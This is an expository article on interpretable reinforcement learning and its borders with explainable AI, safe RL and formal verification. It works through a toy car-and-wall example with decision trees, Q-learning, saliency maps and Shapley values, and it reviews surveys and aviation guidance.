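# Interpretable reinforcement learning and its borders with explainable AI, safe reinforcement learning and formal verification

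## Reinforcement learning policies and four questions about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it for video games, Go, robotics and driving. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In much current work, a neural network computes that rule, and nobody can tell from the network's weights what the agent will do next.

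Four research communities work on this difficulty in different ways. Interpretable reinforcement learning looks for policies that a person can read. Explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of explainable AI, describes what a policy does and why. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the agent within limits. Formal verification proves by computation that a system meets a precise requirement in every case covered, or finds a case where it fails. A policy with one of these virtues may lack the others, as a simple example with a toy car and a wall shows. This is easy to overlook because people in each community often justify their work by the aims of the others.

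### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the agent's problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give it five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- transition probabilities P, where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s
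- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) points out that the problem is hard because the agent does not know P or R in advance and has to learn from acting.

The car's state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall, from 1 to 10, and v is the speed, from 0 to 3, giving forty states. At each step the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, so the new speed v′ is v − 1, v or v + 1, kept between 0 and 3. Then the car moves, and d′ = d − v′. If d′ is 0 or less, the car has crashed and the run ends. Transitions are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The reward is one point per unit of road the car covers in a step, and −10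 for a step that ends in a crash.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy can randomise. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The two policies below are deterministic, and each is a three-node decision tree with one test and two leaves.

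- **Tree A:** if d is at most 6, brake; otherwise accelerate.
- **Tree B:** if d is at most 5, brake; otherwise accelerate.

Here is what happens when the car sets off from a standstill ten units from the wall, and then from nine.

| Start | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (9, 1), (7, 2), (4, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), stopped | the same |
| (9, 0) | (8, 1), (6, 2), (5, 1), (5, 0), stopped | (8, 1), (6, 2), (3, 3), (1, 2), crash |

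The trees disagree only when d is exactly 6, which is four states out of forty. When the car starts ten units from the wall, it jumps from 7 to 4, skipping 6, so the two drives are identical. When it starts from nine, it reaches 6 with speed 2. Tree A then brakes, while tree B accelerates once more, leaving the car three units from the wall at speed 3. Stopping from that speed takes 2 + 1 = 3 units, one more than it has room for.

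Working through the other standing starts by hand shows that tree A stops the car short of the wall from all ten, and tree B from nine. The two trees are equally easy to read, but only tree A is safe from every standing start. Even tree A isn't safe from every state, because no policy can keep the car from hitting the wall if it starts at (1, 3).

### Values, Q-values and neural networks

To learn a policy, an agent needs some way to judge states and actions by what comes after them. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when the agent follows a given policy:

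V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on.

In state (6, 2), the trees choose different actions. The Q-values here use γ = 0.9 and assume that the car follows tree A after its first action. If the car brakes, it covers one unit and then stops, so Q = 1. If it keeps its speed, it covers two units and then one more, so Q = 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. If it accelerates, it covers three units, then two, then crashes, so Q = 3 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 10 = −3.3. Tree A is safe, but it does not make the best choice by this reward, because it brakes where keeping speed would give a higher return. The ranking also depends on the chosen crash penalty. With a penalty of 1 instead of 10, accelerating has the highest value, 3.99, although the car still hits the wall.

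Q-learning is a standard algorithm for estimating these numbers from experience. After each step, in which the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it adjusts one entry of a table. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, states the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. The finished policy takes the action with the highest entry. For the car the table has 120 entries, forty states by three actions, and a patient person could check all of them. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses just such a table as its simple example of a policy that is interpretable by design, provided that the states and actions are few.

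States are seldom few enough to list in a table. A car that sees through a camera, for example, has far too many. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason many methods use a neural network instead. The network takes in features of the state and returns either a Q-value for each action, as in the Deep Q-Network of 2015, or the action probabilities directly. In both cases, the policy the network computes is called a neural policy. A neural policy could choose the same actions as tree A in all forty states and so be exactly as safe, but its weights would look like any other list of numbers.

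### The four questions

**Can a person read the policy?** The answer depends on the policy's form and on the reader. A person can read both trees but not the neural copy of tree A, even though the copy drives the car along the same path as tree A.

**Can anyone account for its decisions?** This question is about the quality of the account, which may come from a separate method after training and may cover a single decision. If an observer asks why the car controlled by tree B accelerated at (6, 2), "because the distance was greater than 5" is a correct and complete answer. But that decision made the crash unavoidable, and the observer could not tell this from the answer.

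**Does the agent stay within its limits, while it learns and while it acts?** A good final policy answers only the second part of this question. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros. In state (1, 2), all three actions hit the wall. The update rule passes only the *largest* of the three entries back to the previous state, and that entry stays at zero until the agent has tried all three actions. The car therefore has to crash from (1, 2) once with each action before the entries for (3, 3) can reflect the danger. The final policy may still be as safe as tree A. Crashes during training do no harm in a simulator, but on a real road they would be the main objection to the method.

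**Has anyone proved a stated property?** A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. For the car, the specification might be that d never falls to 0 or below from any standing start. Ten traces prove this for tree A, because the motion is deterministic, there are only ten such starts, and in each case the car comes to rest and stays there. A tester who always started the car ten units out could run tree B a million times and see no crash. Marzari and colleagues likewise note that testing alone cannot rule out failures in trained networks. They add that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound. The proof therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy together with its environment, where each action affects the next state. Tree B's fault shows up only in this loop, since accelerating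 at distance 6 does no harm in that step but leads to a crash two steps later.

### Where the four communities came from

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) introduced the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" for a military training simulation whose users struggled to understand what the computer-controlled soldiers were doing. The precedent was medical expert systems, diagnostic programs that could explain their own reasoning. Most later work on explainable machine learning dealt with classifiers rather than agents that act. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that covered both. The programme's page lists two challenge areas, classifying events in multimedia data and building decision policies for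 autonomous systems in simulated missions. Milani and colleagues trace the recent interest in explaining reinforcement learning to this programme.

Interpretable reinforcement learning has no such founding moment, and its methods appear piecemeal in the older literature. Saulières lists, for example, a 2012 paper in which Maes and colleagues searched for policies among simple closed-form formulas. In 2021, Glanois and colleagues argued that interpretable reinforcement learning should be treated separately from explainable reinforcement learning, because interpretability is a property of a model, whereas explanation is something people do to a model afterwards.

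The oldest roots of safe reinforcement learning are in control. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which gathered scattered work under that name, cites Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper on decisions that weigh risk as well as average return. In 1994, Heger proposed that an agent should maximise its worst outcome. Altman's 1999 book set out the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as the prevalent formalism today.

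Formal verification was first developed for software. As programs took over safety-critical jobs, engineers wanted stronger assurance than testing could give. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting tools, which include temporal logic and model checking. Temporal logic, which Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, lets an engineer write requirements with words such as "always" and "eventually". Model checking exhaustively searches everything that a model of the program can do. Verification of neural networks came much later. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network was the prototype's controller, according to *Toward Scalable Verification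 for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), so one of the early targets of neural network verification was a policy.

### How surveys divide the field

Each community has its own surveys, which classify the work differently. García and Fernández sort safe methods by whether the designer changes the quantity the agent optimises or the way it explores. Milani and colleagues sort explanations by whether they concern a single action, the experience of training or long-term behaviour. Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one step or many, and how strong it is. They find even the verification literature "conceptually fragmented".

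Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, reports that researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have no agreed taxonomy either, and proposes one that first sorts work by what it explains. In the review, 176 works explain a whole policy, 90 a single action and only 13 a sequence of actions. Saulières attributes the shortage of work on sequences to the influence of research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain. The shortage matters to anyone worried about crashes, because what goes wrong with tree B is a sequence of actions.

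The borders between communities get less attention. Saulières lists model checking among the neighbouring domains that deserve more interest from explainability researchers, but does not include safe reinforcement learning. Other surveys combine the communities' aims. Glanois and colleagues want interpretable policies so that people can inspect them before deployment, to help make them safe and verifiable. Manganaris and colleagues see potential for formal methods to provide interpretability, behavioural guarantees and safety together. Tree B shows that inspecting a policy may not be enough to establish that it is safe. A person can read the whole tree in a few seconds and still miss the crash, because the crash depends on how the car moves as well as on the rule. However, the tree's simplicity makes it possible to find the crash with pencil and paper, so readability does seem to help.

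Some groups now work on all of this in one project. In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues describe an aquatic drone for monitoring water quality. They penalise risky actions during training, learn logical approximations of the policy as explanations, use neural network verification to map the regions where the policy is unsafe, and add a control layer that keeps the drone out of them. In simulation, adding the control layer to a policy from a standard training algorithm cut the collision rate from 11.22% to zero. Success in reaching the goal rose from 84.2% to 87.0%, a difference well within the spread of the results. The comparison tests only the control layer, so the drop in collisions can't be attributed to the logical approximations.

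## Interpretable policies and explained policies

The logical rules for the aquatic drone described its policy, but a neural network still selected the actions. If the rules had selected the actions, they would have been the policy, and anyone who read them would have known what the drone would do. The evidence the rules need depends on this distinction, but researchers don't agree on the terms for it.

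### Three senses of interpretability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, often without defining any of them. The paper discusses predictive models, not reinforcement learning, but its three senses of transparency also apply to policies.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can grasp all of it at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. Trees A and B are both simulatable because each has only one comparison. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) states that there is no established protocol for measuring simulatability, and uses the number of correct answers people give to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

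A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Tree A is more decomposable than tree B. A step at top speed takes the car 3 units forward, and braking takes it another 2 + 1, so it needs more than 6 units of road, which explains the 6 in tree A. Nothing in the car's motion explains the 5 in tree B, and a reader who knows how the car moves can take that as a clue to the tree's fault.

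A training procedure has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it converges. Tabular Q-learning provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Lipton notes that deep learning has no comparable guarantee.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. If an engineer replaced d in tree A with an unlabelled sensor reading, the tree would still be simulatable, but no reader could tell what the threshold meant. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of prediction models, treats them as separate dimensions, as Lipton does. It limits the depth of its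 decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### Unsettled names

All three senses describe a model or its training. Lipton contrasts them with post-hoc interpretation, which extracts information from a trained model but may not show how the model works. In one of Lipton's examples, a second model describes a game-playing agent's strategy in words. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its descriptions could be plausible but wrong about the agent.

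Glanois and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability in nearly the same way. They add that both depend on the observer, and that an agent has several parts to interpret: its inputs, its model of the environment and of what is preferable, and its decision-making.

Other surveys use these words differently. Saulières uses "explanation" for both readable policies and explanations added afterwards, "by abuse of language". Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use "interpretability" for the ability to produce explanations and present them so that non-experts can predict what a model will do. This is close to what Glanois and colleagues call explainability.

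The surveys also classify the same work differently. Puiutta and Veith sort methods by whether the model is readable from the start or explained afterwards, and by whether the explanation covers all of the model's behaviour or one decision. Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL), by Verma and colleagues (2018), first trains a neural policy and then searches for a program in a readable language whose outputs are as close as possible to the network's. Puiutta and Veith class PIRL as intrinsically interpretable, Milani and colleagues put it among methods that convert an existing policy into a readable format, and Saulières lists it as a surrogate.

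Such decisions affect the totals. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and about 35 that learn a surrogate. But 20 of the 54 learn hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among learned skills. Only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. Without the 20 hierarchical works, the two groups are about equal in size.

### One tree, two uses

PIRL is hard to classify because its program starts as an imitation of a neural network but ends up driving a simulated racing car by itself. Decision trees distilled from a neural policy, or trained to imitate it, are hard to classify for the same reason. Such a tree is an interpretable policy if it controls the agent, but a post-hoc explanation if the network stays in control and people use the tree to understand the network.

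When a decision tree derived from a network replaces that network as the controller, performance matters most. Whether the two agree no longer matters much, and a tree that avoids some of the network's mistakes is an improvement. If the tree is used to explain the network, however, it needs fidelity, and a tree that performs better than the network gives a false picture of it. Milani and colleagues caution that a surrogate explains "the approximated model, not the original policy". This caution applies only while the original policy is still in control.

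Suppose a neural policy chooses the same action as tree A in all forty states, and three engineers each distil it. One gets tree A, another gets tree B, and the third gets a more cautious tree C, which brakes if d is at most 7 and otherwise accelerates.

| Tree | Brakes when d is at most | Fidelity to the network | Crashes from the ten standing starts | Road covered from (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
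| A | 6 | 40/40 = 100% | 0 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 36/40 = 90% | 1 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 36/40 = 90% | 0 | 4 |

Trees B and C have the same fidelity, but only tree B crashes. Fidelity also gives equal weight to tree B's four disagreements with the network, although some are more serious than others. At (6, 0) and (6, 1) the car can accelerate once more and still stop in time, but at (6, 2) and (6, 3) it can't.

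Now suppose the network drives like tree B and an engineer distils it into tree A. Fidelity is again 90%. An inspector who tries all ten standing starts on tree A finds no crash and approves the network, which then hits the wall from (9, 0). This is the more dangerous error, because the explanation is safer than the policy.

The percentage also depends on which states one counts. Trees A and B agree in all seven states along tree A's drive from (10, 0), but in four out of five along its drive from (9, 0). Milani and colleagues point out that an imitator learns only from the states its expert visited and may fail in new ones. Some distillation methods, such as VIPER, therefore give more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

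### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should stop relying on explanations of black boxes when the stakes are high, and should use interpretable models instead. The main premises are these:

1. An interpretable model can often perform as well as a black box.
2. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it.
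3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. A black box with an explanation is harder to check and correct than a single readable model.

The evidence for equal performance comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin expects such results more generally because a finite data set usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that, if the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

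Policies can have a similar freedom. From the ten standing starts, tree A takes the car through only 22 of the forty states. A policy could choose any action in the other 18 without changing the drives. With three actions per state, at least 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, policies drive exactly like tree A from a standing start. Most of them would be very hard to read, unlike tree A.

Rudin doubts explanations because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. An explanation may also match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through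 the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

This reasoning is strongest against a surrogate for a whole model. An explanation of only part of a model's behaviour can be true without replacing the model. For example, "The car brakes at distance 6, whatever its speed" is true of the network that copies tree A. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) takes a middle position, finding that most methods of the time were at best reliable locally and misleading globally.

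Rudin shows that an explanation can leave out important detail. A map of the parts of an image that a classifier uses can be almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A person who suspects a fault has to troubleshoot both the black box and its explanation. If COMPAS were open, a judge could see at once that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be allowed for such decisions.

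### Performance, pixels and size

Rudin's evidence on performance is mainly about classifiers, so PIRL's mixed racing results are more relevant here. Puiutta and Veith report that the neural policy set faster lap times. The programs steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks that were not part of training. The choice between them may therefore depend on whether speed or robustness matters more.

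Puiutta and Veith treat a trade-off between performance and transparency as a general fact and illustrate it with a schematic curve, although Rudin had already objected to a similar curve in DARPA's announcement of its explainability programme because no data supported it. Lipton, by contrast, warns that giving up predictive power for a transparent model could hinder improvements in health care, even though doctors may trust such a model sooner.

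Image inputs are a harder problem. PIRL's experiments used symbolic inputs rather than images. Rudin accepts that a rule about a few individual pixels would make no sense, and for vision offers an interpretable network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

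An engineer could also have one network turn the image into a few meaningful features and let a readable tree act on them. The tree's decisions then depend on how accurate those features are. Suppose tree A gets its distance from a camera system that always overestimates by one unit. It brakes when the estimate is at most 6, so the true distance is then at most 5. The car now behaves exactly as it would under tree B, although tree A itself has not changed. Glanois and colleagues seem right to treat readable inputs as a separate requirement.

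Readable models can also grow too large to read. Rudin complains that older methods for building trees add conditions one by one and may use 200 where 5 would do. The alternative is to search for the model that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to make the model one term smaller. With λ = 0.01, an extra condition has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

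This formula is less suitable for distilling a policy. Trees B and C each misclassify four of the forty states and have the same size, so they get the same score. To prefer tree C, the engineer would have to count crashes or lost reward instead of disagreements.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, not even a decision tree. A full binary tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. A person can follow any one decision in ten comparisons but could not take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output. The large tree has only the second kind. If it controls a car, a person can trace why the car braked just now, but will need a computer to search the tree for cases where the car accelerates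 close to the wall.

But a neural network can be small enough to read, as Glanois and colleagues note. For example, a single artificial neuron can compute 6.5 − d and brake if the result is positive, which is the same policy as tree A.

Attention modules are harder to classify. They are parts of a network that assign weights to pieces of the input, and pieces with larger weights have more influence on the output. Milani and colleagues group attention with saliency maps, which are images that highlight the regions important for a decision. This seems better than calling attention an interpretable design. The weights are part of the network's own computation, but they show only which inputs matter, not how the network uses them. Trees A and B both use distance and ignore speed, so an attention display would put all the weight on distance in both cases and would not reveal the crash.

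A hierarchical policy can have a readable high-level plan even when the skills that carry it out are opaque. Shu and colleagues trained an agent to handle blocks in a Minecraft game, where a task such as "stack blue" breaks down into finding, getting and putting down a block. The agent can call on a learned skill only through a verbal instruction, so a person can follow its plan. Puiutta and Veith class this approach as intrinsically interpretable.

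But a readable name does not guarantee what the skill does. Suppose the car's written plan is the same as tree A, "accelerate until the distance is at most 6, then stop", but a neural network does the stopping. If the network brakes one step late, a car starting from (10, 0) reaches (4, 3), continues to (1, 3) and crashes.

Glanois and colleagues handle such cases by assessing each component separately. A reviewer could call the car's plan simulatable and its stopping skill opaque, then assess the inputs. This is clumsier than calling the whole policy interpretable, but it helps an inspector see which components to examine.

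### Readable for whom

Glanois and colleagues write mostly from a system designer's viewpoint, whereas Puiutta and Veith want explanations that lay users can follow. This difference may account for some of their disagreement over terms.

Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA identifies four groups who need this information: those who develop systems, those who certify them, those who work with them, and those who analyse their operation afterwards, such as accident investigators.

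EASA then reduces the four groups to two kinds of explainability. Developers, certifiers and investigators need a detailed understanding of how the system works inside, which EASA calls development and post-operational explainability. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, information suited to their current task. Explanations of a whole model are mainly for engineers, certifiers and investigators, while an explanation of a single output could help everyone. EASA also considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the system's performance, so an explanation can't make up for missing evidence that the system works.

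*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a system where the difference between an interpretable policy and an explained one would matter. The Alan Turing Institute, the air navigation company NATS and the University of Exeter have built a digital twin of the London Area Control Centre and trained an agent in it to manage aircraft. An engineer could spend weeks studying a large decision tree distilled from such an agent, but a controller with two aircraft converging would have time for perhaps one sentence explaining one instruction.

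EASA's guidance is not yet binding, and Issue 2 does not cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026 the agency released a Proposed Issue 03 that covers it, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference, EASA still described that issue as proposed. The agency's draft specifications on AI trustworthiness, from November 2025, are also still proposals.

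## Explainable AI methods applied to agents that act over time

A controller who wants a one-sentence explanation of one instruction is asking about a single decision. Researchers had already built many tools for explaining single decisions by classifiers, which label inputs such as images or loan applications. These tools work on policies with little change, because a policy also turns an input into an output. However, a policy's output, unlike a classifier's label, affects its next input, and a tool that examines one input at a time can't show what happens afterwards.

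### Saliency maps

Saliency maps take the form of a heat map over the image, whether the output is a classifier's label or an agent's action. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen. Their method removes information from one small region at a time:

1. Blur the current frame around one pixel, most strongly at the centre, and leave the earlier frames alone.
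2. Run the network on the original frame I and on the blurred frame I′.
3. Score the region as S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before turning them into probabilities.
4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, and colour the frame by score.

The method blurs part of the image because a grey square would add new edges and colours. Applying the same steps to the network's estimate of future reward gives a second map.

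Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer by adding to the screen "hint pixels" that encoded an expert agent's most likely move. Some agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints, while control agents saw random ones. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The maps also helped with debugging by showing that weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to notice that an agent got a reward of zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

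Claims about strategy are harder to check. Just before one agent hit its winning shot in Pong, its saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was playing a memorised sequence. That may be true, but the map shows only that blurring the ball in one frame had little effect on the network's output. The network had a memory, so it could still have used information about the ball from earlier, unblurred frames.

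### Testing the stories told from the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims included an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment.

Blurring pixels produces pictures that the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues therefore used versions of Atari games with adjustable settings, which let them change the state of the game and have the game draw the new picture. They first put each claim in a testable form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is right, saliency should follow the object when an experimenter moves it without changing its meaning.

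In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and people say the agents aim at it. The tunnel was salient, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, it became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent performed worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The result partly supports the saliency maps, since the score did affect play, as they suggested.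 However, the maps could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its performance most.

The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance was only weakly correlated with its saliency. Two of the five correlations were statistically significant, and they had opposite signs. Moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference to their saliency.

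Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. This seems right, although their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm. Their test also assumes that an agent that has learned about tunnels will respond to them equally everywhere. An agent that aims only at tunnels on the right would fail the test, even though the original explanation would be too general but not baseless.

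Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, noted that this approach still relies on people inspecting maps by eye. They ran automatic tests of five methods on four games. One test scrambles the network's layers, starting with the output layer, and checks whether the map changes, as it should if it reflects what the network learned. The Greydanus method depended surprisingly little on the output layer. Its formula adds up changes in all the actions' scores, and counting only the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

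Another test hides the whole frame and then uncovers pixels in their supposed order of importance, measuring how quickly the agent's original preference returns. No method did best throughout. Random maps beat all five methods in two of the four games when random noise hid the frame and the test measured the chosen action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the state's overall value. Two of the methods improved when Huber and colleagues changed how these methods altered the image, but the changed versions did little better than random maps when black pixels hid the frame. A user therefore has to decide in advance what kind of missing information matters.

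### Shapley values

When the inputs are named quantities and not pixels, researchers often use Shapley values, which come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earn it together. For a policy, the features of the state are the players and the output is the payoff. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the credit due to feature i as

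φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × ( f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) )

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i. The term f(C) is the average output when only the features in C are known and the rest vary over a background set of states. In other words, the features become known one at a time in a random order, and each gets the average change it causes.

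Both trees accelerate when the car is at (10, 2). If "accelerate" counts as 1 and "brake" as 0, and the background is all forty states with equal weight, the output is the probability of accelerating. Reading it as a probability matters because, as Beechey and colleagues note, averaging the actions themselves is meaningless when they are separate options like these.

| Known | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
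| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Speed is 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Distance is 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to distance** | **0.6** | **0.5** |
| **Credit to speed** | **0** | **0** |

Two features can be learned in two orders. In tree A, learning the distance raises the output from 0.4 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so distance gets 0.6. Learning the speed never changes the output, so speed gets 0.

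Like an attention display, the credits correctly show that both trees ignore speed, but they do not show which one crashes, because 0.6 and 0.5 are only the shares of states in which each tree brakes. The cautious tree C would get a credit of 0.7 for distance, and so would an absurd rule that accelerates at distances 1, 2 and 10 and brakes everywhere else.

The zeros also depend on the background. Many of the forty states never occur, including (10, 2) if the car always starts from a standstill, since reaching speed 2 takes at least three units of road. Beechey and colleagues instead average over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. Suppose the visited states are the seven in tree A's drive from (10, 0), equally weighted. At (4, 3) the car brakes. With no features known, the chance of accelerating is 3/7. Learning that the distance is 4 brings it to zero, but so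 does learning that the speed is 3, because the car has that speed only at (4, 3). Each feature therefore gets −3/14, or about −0.21, so speed receives half the credit even though the tree doesn't use it. The calculation is correct, since speed does help an observer predict the action, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the tree's rule.

The explanation also depends on which output the method explains. In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent in a small grid should go north from every square, so knowing its position can't improve its performance. But Shapley values for its Q-function measure how knowing each coordinate changes the predicted return. In one square, the vertical coordinate gets a value of −0.5 because knowing it lowers the average prediction from 8.5, when nothing is known, to 8.

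*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. An explanation of outcomes measures how the expected return would change if the agent had to act without certain features. For tree B, this would at least take the crash penalty into account. But it would still divide the return between distance and speed, whereas tree B's fault is the number 5 in its rule.

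Computing exact Shapley values requires an output for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. This is easy for the car but infeasible for a state with hundreds of features, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies ways to estimate the values with less computation.

### Benchmarks for feature importance

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods of scoring how important each feature is, using six games, including a commercial basketball game whose state consists of 520 numbers. Two of its five tests set features to zero, which should change the agent's action if the features are important but not if they are unimportant. Two more add a little noise to the features instead and measure how much the output changes. The last tests whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly.

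Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the policy and calculates Shapley values for the trees. It came first in seven of eight comparisons that used zeroing, but the noise tests were less favourable. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, noise in the features that TabularSHAP ranked as unimportant changed the network's output more than noise in the important ones (0.522 against 0.452). Xiong and colleagues attribute this to noise being an imprecise test. Alternatively, the trees may have copied the network's actions but not its sensitivities, which is a risk with any surrogate.

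Zeroing a feature can understate its importance. In the car example, a distance of zero means that the car is at the wall, so tree A brakes. Tree A already brakes in 24 of the 40 states, so zeroing the distance leaves 60% of its actions unchanged, even though they depend only on distance.

Shapley values can still help engineers find a fault. Xiong and colleagues describe bots in the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that kept repeating an attack before using a special skill that should have followed it immediately. Analysis of one such moment showed that the main reason for the delay was an input marking the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this input to a bug that failed to register that the bot was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the combination. The engineers used the attribution to decide where to look and the repair to confirm the cause, which is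 close to what Atrey and colleagues recommend.

*ReShap* (2026) compares recent methods by whether their explanations prescribe the same actions as the policy. It marks Shapley-based attribution "not applicable", since a list of credits prescribes no action. Researchers therefore cannot measure percentage agreement as they do for surrogates, and have to rely on indirect tests such as zeroing.

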